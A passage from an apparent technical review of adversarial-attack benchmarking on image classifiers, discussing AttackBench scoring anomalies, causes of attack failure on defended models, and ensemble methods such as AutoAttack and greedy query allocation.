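The limit also suits attacks whose defaults assume about 1,000 steps. Cinà and colleagues chose it to match earlier papers, including those that introduced DDN, ALMA and FMN, and they add in the conference version that it is enough for the algorithms to converge. Several of the benchmark's authors designed those attacks, and two of them wrote AdvLib. ALMA's poor average suggests that the rules were not chosen to favor these attacks, but an attack tuned for 1,000 steps still has an advantage under this limit.

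Comparing attacks without a query limit also biases the ranking. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that it gives attacks with internal restarts or searches for good settings an unfair advantage over methods that need less computation. A weak attack with a hundred restarts can beat a strong one with a single start because it uses more computation. This argument is convincing for a tester with a fixed amount of computing time. It is less so for someone who wants the smallest perturbation regardless of computing time, because an attack that improves slowly may overtake DDN after 20,000 passes.

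Attacks under the same limit can also use very different numbers of passes. On the undefended model, the original APGD-t scored 98.9% with an average of 1,115 passes per image, and DDN scored 98.0% with 2,000. Foolbox's DeepFool stopped after 161 and scored 67.2%. The benchmark doesn't show whether DDN would still beat DeepFool with only 161 passes. The stored results contain each image's final distance and pass count, not the distances reached along the way, so ranking the attacks at another limit would require new runs. A more informative benchmark would score every attack at several limits.

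### A score of 66.2% for an attack that did nothing

The TorchAttacks version of APGD stopped after one forward pass per image, so it should score zero on every model. However, its published average over the five models is 63.0%, well above the 40.6% for Foolbox's DeepFool, which succeeded on nearly every image.

The failure to run may come from how the code handles batches. Cinà and colleagues list the same library's APGD, run with one image per batch, among the best l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, at 98.5%.

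The score is a separate problem, and the straight line suggested earlier would account for it. Suppose the scoring code has only the starting point of the curve and joins it to zero accuracy at the end point ε₀. The area under that line is half of ρ(0) × ε₀, where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, and the score becomes

score = 0.5 / (1 − m/ε₀),

where m is the average frontier distance of the correctly classified images. This can never be below 50%, however useless the attack. The five scores of the TorchAttacks version are 66.2%, 59.6%, 62.4%, 56.1% and 70.9%. The first would require m to be about 24% of ε₀ on the undefended model, which anyone with the stored distances could check.

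Two other patterns in the results fit the same explanation:

- The formula depends only on the model, so two different attacks that find nothing should get the same score. Two attacks did so in the tests that limit the largest single change: the TorchAttacks APGD and ART's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. Both score 56.4% on the Xiao model and 59.2% on the Zhang model.
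- A few successes at large distances should lower the score, because the curve then stays high until the last success before the line begins to fall. Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack fooled the undefended model on about 20 more images than the TorchAttacks APGD did, and scores only 26.5%. Under the printed formula, 20 images out of almost 9,500 should be worth well under 1%.

Neither the AttackBench paper nor *Evaluating the Evaluators* mentions such a straight line. Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues don't mention one either in *AttackBenchLib*, which documents a later rewrite of the benchmark's software. The line therefore remains an inference from the published numbers.

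Whatever the cause, the error can reverse a comparison between libraries. On the Xiao model, the original FAB succeeded on 93.6% of images but scored 1.4%. The TorchAttacks version scored 50.0%, though it succeeded on only 34.6% of images, almost all of which the model misclassified without an attack. Counting every missing distance as ε₀, as the definition of the score implies, would fix this.

### Checking an implementation before using it

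*Evaluating the Evaluators* reports no new experiments. It draws practical advice from the AttackBench results, chiefly that testers should audit an attack's implementation before relying on it, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. The paper cites the European Union's AI Act, which sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems. A model could pass a robustness test without being robust if the test uses a weak implementation of an attack.

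Two of the paper's examples could mislead a reader comparing l2 attacks. To show how libraries differ, the paper cites a drop in APGD's optimality from 90.9% to 26% in ART, but doesn't say that these are l1 scores. The l2 drop is smaller, from 92.9% to 71.5%. The paper also lists PDPGD among the few attacks that consistently outperform the others, but for l2 on CIFAR-10, PDPGD averages 75.9%, while its simpler relative PDGD averages 91.7%.

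The paper also changes the definition of a successful attack. In the conference version, the formula covers only the size of the perturbation, and the requirement that the model mislabel the image appears only in the accompanying text. The new formula includes both conditions, but as printed it checks the label of the original image instead of the perturbed one. Read literally, it would count only images that the model had misclassified before the attack.

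An audit can begin with numbers that are easy to collect. The fault in the TorchAttacks APGD shows up as a pass count of one, and the fault in DeepRobust's PGD shows up as a low success rate on the Wang model at unlimited perturbation size. Neither check would catch the fault in Foolbox's FMN, which succeeded on every image and made more than 1,600 passes on each. To find that fault, a tester has to run a second implementation on the same images and compare the distances.

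## Why an attack that works on one model fails on another

Even with correct code and enough queries, an attack can do well on one model and badly on another. FAB scores 96.9% on AttackBench's undefended model and 1.2% on the Xiao model. The AttackBench scores mostly contradict the common explanation that adversarial training defeats attacks that work on ordinary models.

### Does adversarial training defeat good attacks?

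Cinà and colleagues tested 42 implementations of l2 attacks. On the undefended model, 19 of them score at least 95%, and 17 of those 19 also score at least 93% on the adversarially trained Wang model. The other two are ART's APGD and TorchAttacks' FAB. The original versions of both attacks are among the 17, so the code is a more likely cause of the two lower scores than the algorithm.

Some weaker methods do drop, with PDPGD falling from 90.1% to 68.5% and DeepFool from 67.2% to 50.0%. Part of the drop comes from the score's scale, which depends on how far the end point ε₀ lies above the average frontier distance. This gap differs between models. If the straight-line explanation for the broken TorchAttacks APGD is right, its scores imply that the average frontier distance is about 24% of ε₀ on the undefended model and 29% on the Wang model. These figures can be used to convert a score into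 the average excess as a share of the frontier's distance, with distances above ε₀ cut off as before.

| Attack | Score, undefended | Score, Wang | Excess, undefended | Excess, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9% | 98.4% | 3% | 4% |
| DDN | 98.0% | 96.6% | 6% | 8% |
| PDPGD | 90.1% | 68.5% | 31% | 75% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 101% | 120% |

On this estimate, DeepFool's perturbations are about twice as large as the frontier's on both models, and more than half of its 17-point drop comes from the change of scale. PDPGD does get worse, but PDGD, which differs mainly in how it reduces the norm, scores 97.9% and 96.8% on the two models, so adversarial training doesn't make their shared approach ineffective.

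The Stutz defence is a form of adversarial training, yet ALMA does badly on it, so adversarial training alone is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work. The evidence for more specific causes is better, but its strength varies. In the table, "tested" means that researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. "Pattern" means that results across models or attacks fit the explanation, but nobody has isolated the cause.

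| Suspected cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Longer distances to the boundary | Pattern, for a few attacks |
| Errors in DeepFool's linear approximation | Tested |
| Pursuit of the wrong class | Tested, though the number of iterations also changed |
| Vanishing cross-entropy gradients | Tested with a limit on the largest single change; little sign of it in l2 results |
| Jumps in the output of k-winners-take-all networks | Pattern |
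| Nearly equal logits after confidence-calibrated training | Conjecture |
| Changes to the image before classification | Tested, against attackers unaware of the defence |

### Longer distances

Adversarial training forces an attack to search farther from the original image. In tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, ALMA's typical perturbation had size 0.10 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 0.71, 0.94 and 1.06 on three adversarially trained ones. An attack that moved in fixed steps of 0.01 would need at least 10 steps to travel that far on the undefended network and at least 106 on the last of the trained ones, so a 100-step run would be too short for the latter.

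In AttackBench, the trust-region attack, which limits each step to the region where its approximation of the network holds, did much worse on the Wang model than on the undefended model. AdvLib's two configurations of the attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of images on the undefended model and used no more than about 400 passes per image. On the Wang model, both used more than 1,400 passes per image and succeeded on less than 39% of images. They probably ran out of queries on many of the images where they failed.

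An attack can also fail on a model because it runs for too few iterations. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked a robust handwritten-digit network from the paper that introduced the Zhang defence. When they cut FMN from 1,000 iterations to 100, its success rate fell from 89% to 68%. The same cut made ALMA's median perturbation four times as large. The experiment had no undefended network for comparison, so it can't show how much of the problem is due to distance to the decision boundary.

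A starting value can also suit the longer distance better. DDN needs only 8 decreases to reach a radius of 0.7, compared with the 46 it needed to reach 0.1 in the earlier example.

Distance is also a poor explanation for some failures on adversarially trained networks. On one network, FMN's typical perturbation was 1.10, 55% larger than ALMA's 0.71. On the other two, where the distances are longer, FMN's was within 2% of ALMA's. The difference must come from something particular to the first network or to FMN's settings on it.

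In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why the smallest perturbations often fail on other models. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starting values and checked whether an adversarial image also changed the copies' predictions. If it did not, they called the image an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot of one particular network. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many of the successful small perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly altered patterns that all the copies relied on.

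Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs at small perturbation sizes, and altering the shared patterns took a much larger change, about 32 steps per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. Crawford and colleagues link bugs to sharp bends in the loss, because a training method that favours flat regions protected networks mainly against bugs. They used only PGD with a limit on the change to each colour value, so the work helps to explain longer distances but doesn't show which attacks are affected.

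### DeepFool's overshoot and wrong angle

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle, as the smallest l2 perturbation does.

For the first check, they shrank DeepFool's perturbations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded how often the shrunken versions still fooled a ResNet-18. The success rate fell sharply only at about 90% of the original length, so the original perturbations had often gone well past the decision boundary. If they had ended on the boundary, almost any shrinking would have restored the correct label.

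The second check measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbation's end point. This cosine should be 1. It averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small early design, but 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WideResNet-28-10. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to 82 degrees, so the perturbation ran almost parallel to the boundary instead of straight towards it.

SuperDeepFool corrects the angle with a projection. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes. If r is the resulting perturbation and w is the gradient of the margin at the end point, it replaces r with

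(r · w / ‖w‖²) w.

The projection keeps only the part of r that points along w, which multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle between them. If the classifier is correct again at the new point, the attack runs DeepFool from there and projects again. Finally, a line search shortens the perturbation until it just crosses the boundary.

The earlier curved example, where the image is at (0.5, 0) and the margin is 1 − b − a², shows both corrections. In that example, DeepFool's perturbation makes an angle of about 15 degrees with the margin's gradient at the point where the perturbation ends.

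| Attack | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.530 |
| DeepFool with a line search | 0.457 |
| DeepFool with one projection | 0.512 |
| DeepFool with one projection and a line search | 0.442 |
| True minimum | 0.442 |

The line search removes the overshoot but keeps the wrong direction, while the projection fixes most of the direction and leaves an overshoot.

SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool to the boundary, projects once, and repeats. On a CIFAR-10 network where DeepFool's median perturbation was 0.15, this schedule gave 0.10. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tried alternating single DeepFool steps with single projections, which gave 0.13, and projecting three times after each step, which gave 0.14. They suspect that repeated projections undo DeepFool's progress, since every projection shortens the perturbation.

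They also measured how much each correction helps on one undefended network and three adversarially trained ones. The sizes below appear to be medians. The last column gives the best result among DDN, ALMA, FMN and FAB, which also used a line search.

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool, line search | SuperDeepFool, line search | Best of four other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
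| Trained with DDN | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Defence by Augustin and colleagues | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Defence by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

SuperDeepFool roughly matches the best of the other attacks on all four networks. In a separate comparison on an undefended network, it needed 25 gradient computations per image, compared with 100 for the versions of DDN, ALMA, FMN and FAB listed there. Small leads should be treated with caution because reported results vary between tables. A different table gives medians 25% to 38% smaller for an adversarially trained network credited to Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, and DeepFool's result on a WideResNet-28-10 is 0.19 in one table and 0.26 in another. AttackBench did not include SuperDeepFool, so it has no score under the shared query limit.

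In these results, DeepFool's perturbations are 2.1 times as large as SuperDeepFool's on the undefended network and 1.3 to 1.9 times as large on the adversarially trained ones. In Croce and Hein's FAB paper, DeepFool was about 30% worse than FAB on both kinds of network. The linear approximation is therefore a weakness of DeepFool, but adversarial training does not consistently make it worse.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues divided the curvature of each network's output by the length of its gradient. The ratio averaged 74 for an ordinary network and 4.3 for the one trained with DDN. The relative error of a linear approximation grows with this ratio multiplied by the distance. At typical distances of 0.10 and 0.71, the products are 7.4 and 3.1, so the approximation has a smaller relative error on the DDN-trained network even though the attack has to travel farther.

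But average curvature doesn't predict DeepFool's errors in general. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling lowered the curvature ratio from 22.8 to 14.9, which should have helped DeepFool. SuperDeepFool's median rose from 0.16 to 0.21, while DeepFool's more than doubled, from 0.40 to 0.90. A tester with only DeepFool would have greatly overestimated the benefit of pooling. One ordinary design choice can therefore change how badly an attack fails, but the reason is still unclear.

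### Pursuing the wrong class

Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks with versions that try each of the nine wrong classes in turn, to measure how much weaker an attack is when it moves toward a class whose boundary isn't the nearest. The table gives robust accuracy on five CIFAR-10 models trained for l2 robustness, at a budget of 0.5. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Defence by | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | APGD-t | FAB | Targeted FAB |
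|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | 74.70% | 74.94% | 72.91% | 74.13% | 73.18% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 69.62% | 70.20% | 69.24% | 69.54% | 69.46% |
| Rice and colleagues | 68.58% | 68.95% | 67.68% | 68.03% | 67.97% |
| Rony and colleagues | 66.59% | 67.02% | 66.44% | 66.81% | 66.74% |
| Ding and colleagues | 66.21% | 66.53% | 66.09% | 66.43% | 66.33% |

APGD-t beats untargeted APGD with the DLR loss on every model, by about one percentage point on average. It also used more computation, because Croce and Hein gave each untargeted attack five starts and each targeted attack nine targets. FAB is a partial control for this difference, because its untargeted version already compares the distances to all nine boundaries at every step, so targeting should help it less. With the same increase in runs, targeted FAB improves on untargeted FAB by at most 0.1 points on four of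 the models. On Augustin and colleagues' model it improves by almost a full point, so extra runs may explain part of APGD-t's larger gain there.

Aiming at a specific wrong class can greatly change how well an attack works. On three CIFAR-10 defences tested under an l∞ limit, targeting lowered the robust accuracy measured with APGD by about 12 points. On handwritten digits, however, targeted APGD did worse than the untargeted version on six of nine models.

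Targeting can also weaken an attack when queries are limited. AdvLib's APGD and APGD-t both use forms of the DLR loss, so comparing them in AttackBench mostly isolates the effect of targeting. Targeting raises optimality by 7.5 points on the Zhang model, 1.9 on the undefended model and 1.1 on the Wang model, but lowers it by 4.5 points on the Stutz model and 5.3 on the Xiao model. The drops may occur because the attack uses queries on unhelpful classes.

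Scionis and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used an algorithm to divide queries among l2 attacks. Targeted runs were worthwhile only after the algorithm had made the gains that took fewer queries. It used no targeted runs when it had 4,000 queries per image, but when it had 12,000, it used 4,700 of them on targeted runs, mostly for PDGD and ALMA.

### Vanishing gradients and the choice of loss

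When a model is very confident, its cross-entropy gradients can round to zero. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead an attack even though small adversarial perturbations exist. Croce and Hein tested this effect by dividing one CIFAR-10 model's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change its true robustness, and running the same PGD attack each time. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. With it, robust accuracy under the attack was far lower.

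Whether a defence appears robust can depend on which of the two losses the attack uses. Under a limit on the largest single change, one model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.5% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against APGD-t. Across 49 models, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best attack, while APGD-t was never more than 12 behind. APGD-t changes both the loss and the target, so these figures don't show how much each change contributes. The rescaling experiment isolates the effect of the logits' scale.

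The five l2 models above do not have this problem. APGD with cross-entropy beats untargeted APGD with DLR on all five, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, even though the DLR version had more restarts. APGD-t's advantage on these models therefore comes from trying several classes rather than from DLR.

AttackBench's results are similar. The original APGD, which uses cross-entropy loss, scores higher than AdvLib's version, which uses DLR loss, on every model except Xiao's, where the DLR version leads by 3.0 points. The cross-entropy version's biggest lead is 10.5 points, on the Zhang model. The two versions also differ in code, so the loss may not explain all of these gaps.

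Anyone testing a new l2 defence can easily repeat the rescaling check. If dividing the logits by a constant lowers robust accuracy, the first result was too high because the attack missed adversarial examples.

### Networks with jumps: k-winners-take-all

The Xiao defence creates a different kind of gradient masking. A tiny change to the image can alter which k outputs a layer keeps, which makes the logits jump. The gradient describes the network's behaviour only while each layer keeps the same outputs.

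DeepFool can miss the nearest error when a layer keeps only the larger of two units. Suppose the units are 1 + x and 1.01 + 0.5x, where x is the change to a single colour value. The margin equals the second unit when that unit is larger, and −2 times the first unit when the first is larger. At x = 0 the second unit is larger, so the margin is 1.01 and its slope is 0.5. DeepFool's formula correctly finds a boundary 1.01/0.5 = 2.02 away in the negative direction. But just beyond x = 0.02 the first unit becomes larger and the margin drops from 1.02 to −2.04, so the nearest error is about a hundred times closer, in the opposite direction.

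An attack that relies on the formula would succeed, but with a huge perturbation. The AttackBench results for FAB and DeepFool are consistent with this. Foolbox's DeepFool fooled the Xiao model on every image, yet its optimality score is 0.9%. Even the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one gradient step at each budget it tries, scores about 38%. FAB and DeepFool also score below 1% on this model when the limit applies to the largest single change, so the failure is not specific to l2.

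DDN, APGD and PDGD score between 83% and 96% on the Xiao model. The jumps can make their gradients misleading too, but none of these attacks sets its step length from the estimated distance to the boundary. They sample gradients at many separate points, and the benchmark keeps the smallest successful perturbation. FMN, which uses the distance estimate only until its first success, scores 81% to 84%. This pattern suggests that the distance formula causes FAB's failure, but nobody has tested this by replacing the formula and leaving the rest of FAB unchanged.

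Good scores on this model may still hide large errors, because AttackBench builds its frontier from gradient-based attacks alone, and jumps can mislead all of them. Croce and Hein also ran Square Attack on a network with the same defence, under a limit on the largest single change. Square Attack is a random search that uses the logits but no gradients.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 79.3% |
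| Targeted FAB | 79.3% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 40.0% |
| APGD-t | 32.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| AutoAttack (the last four combined) | 18.5% |

FAB found no adversarial examples within the budget, and Square Attack beat the best gradient-based attack by 12 points. If the same is true for l2, the frontier on the Xiao model is too high, and so is every attack's optimality score on that model.

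The paper that proposed the defence reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5% without being modified for k-winners-take-all. An adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, could reduce it further by measuring slopes over a wider interval. In the example above, the margin is 0.96 at x = −0.1 and −2.20 at x = 0.1. The average slope between these points is −15.8, so the attack would correctly increase x. In a real network, the attacker can average such differences over many random directions. This takes far more forward passes than computing a gradient, but it lets the attack find the nearby error despite the jumps.

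### Confidence-calibrated training

The Stutz defence trains a network to become less confident as an image moves in an adversarial direction, so that a user can reject images on which its confidence is too low. AttackBench and Scionis and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, whatever the confidence, so they test the classifier without the rejection step the defence relies on. Under this rule, AutoAttack and all the ensembles that Scionis and colleagues built reduce the Stutz model's accuracy to 0% at an l2 budget of 0.5.

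Most leading attacks also find near-minimal perturbations on this model, but ALMA scores only 62.5%, possibly because it uses the DLR loss. When confidence is low, the logits are close together, and DLR divides by the difference between the largest and the third-largest. Raising the second-largest logit by 0.01 changes the loss by 0.0025 when the logits are 5, 3 and 1, but by 0.5, or 200 times as much, when they are 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. This sensitivity could disrupt ALMA's penalty weight, which depends on the size of the loss.

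Other scores partly support this. APGD-t uses a form of DLR and scores 92.0% or 90.4% on this model, depending on the version, while APGD with cross-entropy scores 96.6%. Like ALMA, PDGD adjusts a weight as it searches, but it uses no ratio of logits and scores 97.7%. FMN fits less well, because it uses the plain logit difference and scores 93.7%. Running ALMA with a different loss on the same model would show whether the loss is the cause.

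### Defences that change the image first

Some defences act after the attack has finished. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding a little random noise to an adversarial image often restores the correct label. To find a more effective change than noise, its method, Hedge Defense, takes 20 gradient steps before classifying any image, each meant to increase the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all classes.

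The method relies on adversarial training making the true class's score less sensitive to small changes than the other classes' scores. Suppose a wrong class leads the true class by 0.1, and a hedging step lowers the wrong class's score by 0.3 and the true class's by 0.1. The true class then leads by 0.1. If the wrong class had led by 2, the same step would not have changed the label.

Attacks that stop at the boundary are therefore the most likely to fail on another model. The table shows robust accuracy on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by Gowal and colleagues. Both the attack and the adversarial training could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

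| Attack | No change | Random noise | Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 66.7% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| APGD-t | 66.2% | 67.5% | 73.0% |
| PGD | 69.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Best of nine attacks on each image | 66.2% | 66.2% | 68.6% |

On one adversarially trained model, Hedge Defense raised accuracy by 15.6 points against FAB and by 6.8 points against APGD-t. The gain against FAB was also the larger of the two on six of the other seven adversarially trained models for which Wu and colleagues list full results. On an undefended network, noise alone raised accuracy under FAB from almost zero to 84%, but left it at zero under PGD.

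Crawford and colleagues found that images they had built to fool only one network were similarly fragile. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training, 86% of these images went back to their original label, compared with about 5% of ordinary PGD images.

FAB does worse here because it finds very small perturbations, as a minimum-norm attack should, and these leave almost no margin for later changes to the image. PGD and APGD keep increasing the loss within the perturbation budget, so their images tend to end up farther past the decision boundary. A ranking by smallest perturbation can therefore be a poor guide to which attacks will work on a system that alters its inputs.

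The attacks in this comparison targeted the network without Hedge Defense, so the gains apply only to an attacker who doesn't know about it. An adaptive attacker could count a perturbation as successful only if it still causes a misclassification after the hedging steps, or push FAB's result as far past the boundary as the perturbation budget allows. Combining the nine existing attacks already cuts the gain to 2.5 points.

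The defence also changes which attack is strongest. APGD-t beats plain PGD on seven of the eight adversarially trained models without the defence, but PGD beats APGD-t on six of those seven when the defence is added.

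## Combining attacks to get closer to the worst case for each image

A tester who doesn't know which attack will work best on a model can run several and keep the smallest perturbation for each image. This ensemble does at least as well as its best member on every image, and it does better than every member over the whole test set if no single attack is best on all the images. Cinà and colleagues suggest combining attacks because none of those they tested reached an average optimality of 100%.

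### Why a weak attack can improve an ensemble

An attack's value in an ensemble depends on what the other attacks miss. The table shows the distances three hypothetical attacks find on the same three images.

| Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean | Mean when combined with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| U | 0.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.47 |

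T is nearly as good as S, but adding it to the ensemble changes nothing because S does better on every image. U has by far the largest mean, but adding it improves the ensemble, which takes U's result on image 1 and S's results on the other two. Running U on those two images wastes queries but does no other harm.

The AttackBench scores show the same effect across models. Averaging the better of two attacks' scores on each model gives a lower bound on their ensemble's average score. DDN alone averages 92.9%. Pairing it with FMN, which averages 90.8%, leaves the bound at 92.9%, while pairing it with PDGD, which averages 91.7%, raises the bound to 93.1%. ALMA averages only 76.0% but raises the bound to 93.4%, because it beats DDN on the undefended and Wang models. Among the seven attacks compared earlier, APGD-t raises DDN's bound the most, to 95.4%. The ensembles' true averages may be higher,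 since two attacks can also each do better on different images when attacking the same model.

### AutoAttack

In 2020, most papers on defences still relied on PGD or weaker versions of it, according to Croce and Hein. They combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which tests a model at one perturbation budget and needs no tuning. It runs them in a fixed order:

1. APGD with cross-entropy loss, in a single run.
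2. APGD-t, with nine target classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search that uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. Each attack after the first runs only on the images that the previous attacks failed on, so robust models take longer to test. An image on which all four attacks fail takes about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 passes, while one on which the first attack succeeds takes at most about 200. At an l2 budget of 0.5, Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 195 passes per image on the Stutz model, whose accuracy fell to zero, and 7,566 on an l2-trained model by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, which kept 77.1% accuracy.

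Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining different kinds of attack. First, some models make one attack fail almost completely, but at least one of the four attacks always worked in their tests. Second, attacks that reduce a model to similar robust accuracy can succeed on different images.

AutoAttack was tested on over 50 models from 35 papers. On 48 of the 49 models without random components, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD. AutoAttack used the same settings on every model and was not adapted to individual defences, so these figures show how unreliable robustness tests were before 2020.

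The benefit of combining attacks depended on the norm. On one l∞ model, the best single attack left 29.1% of images correctly classified, and the full ensemble left 26.9%. On all five CIFAR-10 models trained for l2 robustness, however, APGD-t alone gave the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack. In the 10,000-image test set, the other three attacks succeeded on no image where APGD-t had failed.

### What each part adds under l2

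In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues repeated this check on newer models. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the success rate and the average number of queries per image as they added each attack. The table gives their results at an l2 budget of 0.5 for three adversarially trained models.

| Attacks run so far | Wang | Gowal | Debenedetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 16.1%, 199 queries | 32.4%, 186 queries | 27.3%, 195 queries |
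| + APGD-t | 17.2%, 1,709 | 34.2%, 1,388 | 28.5%, 1,500 |
| + targeted FAB | 17.2%, 3,969 | 34.2%, 3,183 | 28.5%, 3,451 |
| + Square Attack | 17.2%, 8,112 | 34.2%, 6,476 | 28.5%, 7,029 |

FAB and Square Attack used almost four fifths of the queries without adding any successes. FAB succeeds on the same images as APGD-t, like attack T in the example, and it ran only on images that APGD-t had already failed on, so it added nothing. This doesn't make FAB a weak attack, since robust accuracy under FAB was within 0.3 points of robust accuracy under APGD-t in Croce and Hein's l2 tests.

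Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard adversarially trained models, and all four attacks when a tester suspects gradient masking. On a k-winners-take-all network under an l∞ limit, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. The advice is sound for measuring robust accuracy at one budget, but a tester must know whether gradient masking is present before choosing to run only two attacks. Running Square Attack on a small sample of the surviving images would test for it with little compute.

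### Building ensembles within a query limit

AutoAttack measures one point on the robustness curve, and its users can't choose how many queries it makes. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. An ensemble produces the whole curve in one run, and the user chooses a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

The starting pool for l2 had six attacks: ALMA, DDN, FMN, PDGD, PDPGD and a new version of APGD. Each run takes 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. Besides its untargeted run, every attack has nine targeted runs, one for each wrong class on CIFAR-10. All except ALMA and DDN have five more runs from random starting points. Any wrong label counts as a success in a targeted run, so the target only guides the search. Counting the new APGD as two attacks, one for each of its two losses, gives 95 runs and 95,000 queries per image. The attack frontier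 uses this entire pool, while the largest ensemble uses about an eighth as many queries.

APGD_min, a new minimum-norm version of APGD, replaces the original's search over many budgets with a single run in which the radius changes. Much as FMN does, it starts with a radius based on an estimate of the distance to the boundary, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it otherwise.

APGD's step size also has to change because APGD was designed for a fixed radius. APGD_min multiplies the step by the ratio of the new radius to the old one. If the radius falls from 0.40 to 0.38, a step of 0.20 becomes 0.19. APGD_min keeps APGD's checkpoints, where it can halve the step and return to the best adversarial example. With 1,000 queries, it can take 500 steps in one search.

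**The greedy rule.** Scionis and colleagues then had to decide how many queries to give each run. Trying every allocation is impossible, so they begin with an empty ensemble and add queries in steps. They may start a run or extend an existing one, to any multiple of 100 queries up to 1,000. For each option they calculate

gain per query = increase in average optimality / extra queries,

and choose the option with the largest value. They repeat this until they reach the limit or no option helps.

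Suppose extending ALMA by 500 queries would raise average optimality by 0.5 points, and a new PDGD run of 200 queries would raise it by 0.3. The rule chooses PDGD because it gains 0.15 points per 100 queries, compared with 0.10 for ALMA. The rule then recalculates ALMA's gain, which may be smaller if PDGD has already found the same improvements.

Scionis and colleagues had recorded every run's smallest distance after every ten queries, so they could calculate these gains without running the attacks again. A random restart requires the ordinary run of the same attack, and a targeted run can't get more queries than the run for the next more likely class. The rule never removes queries, so each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, and a tester can start with 4,000 queries and continue to 12,000 without losing any work.

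The rule is a heuristic and can miss the best allocation. With 1,000 queries left, it would select a run that gains 0.3 points for 300 queries over one that gains 0.6 points for 1,000, and the remaining 700 queries would be too few for the second run.

### ALMA is in the ensemble and DDN is not

Scionis and colleagues used 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per model. They applied the greedy rule to 17 training models and kept the other 13 for testing. The table shows how the rule divided the queries for l2, with ordinary, targeted and restarted runs added together.

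| Attack | 4,000 limit | 8,000 limit | 12,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDGD | 1,400 | 4,300 | 6,100 |
| ALMA | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| APGD_min, DLR loss | 1,100 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| APGD_min, cross-entropy | 500 | 900 | 1,100 |
| DDN, FMN and PDPGD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DDN ties for first place in AttackBench's average but gets no queries here. Despite its low AttackBench average, ALMA is the only attack whose ordinary run gets the full 1,000 queries under the lowest limit.

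The choice of models partly explains why the ensemble includes ALMA despite its low average score. The average is low because of ALMA's results on the Stutz and Xiao models, while ALMA leads on the adversarially trained Wang model. The 17 training models include the Stutz model but not the Xiao model, and most are adversarially trained in similar ways, so ALMA may be one of the best single attacks on that set. The Stutz model is better evidence that attacks complement each other. ALMA scores 62.5% on it in AttackBench, but the 4,000-query ensemble reaches 98.6% because other attacks succeed where ALMA fails.

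DDN's absence doesn't mean that it performed badly, because an attack that is always close to the best result but rarely achieves it adds little to an ensemble. DDN's clearest lead in AttackBench is also on the Zhang model, which isn't in the new set of models. AttackBench's ranking is still more relevant for a tester who can run only one attack on an unfamiliar defence.

### Results against AutoAttack

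With 12,000 queries, the l2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality score on 12 of the 13 held-out models. It averaged 99.6%, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. The 4,000-query ensemble averaged 98.8% and beat AutoAttack on the same 12 models. On the remaining model, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist changes to a few pixels, AutoAttack scored 99.99% and the largest ensemble scored 99.95%.

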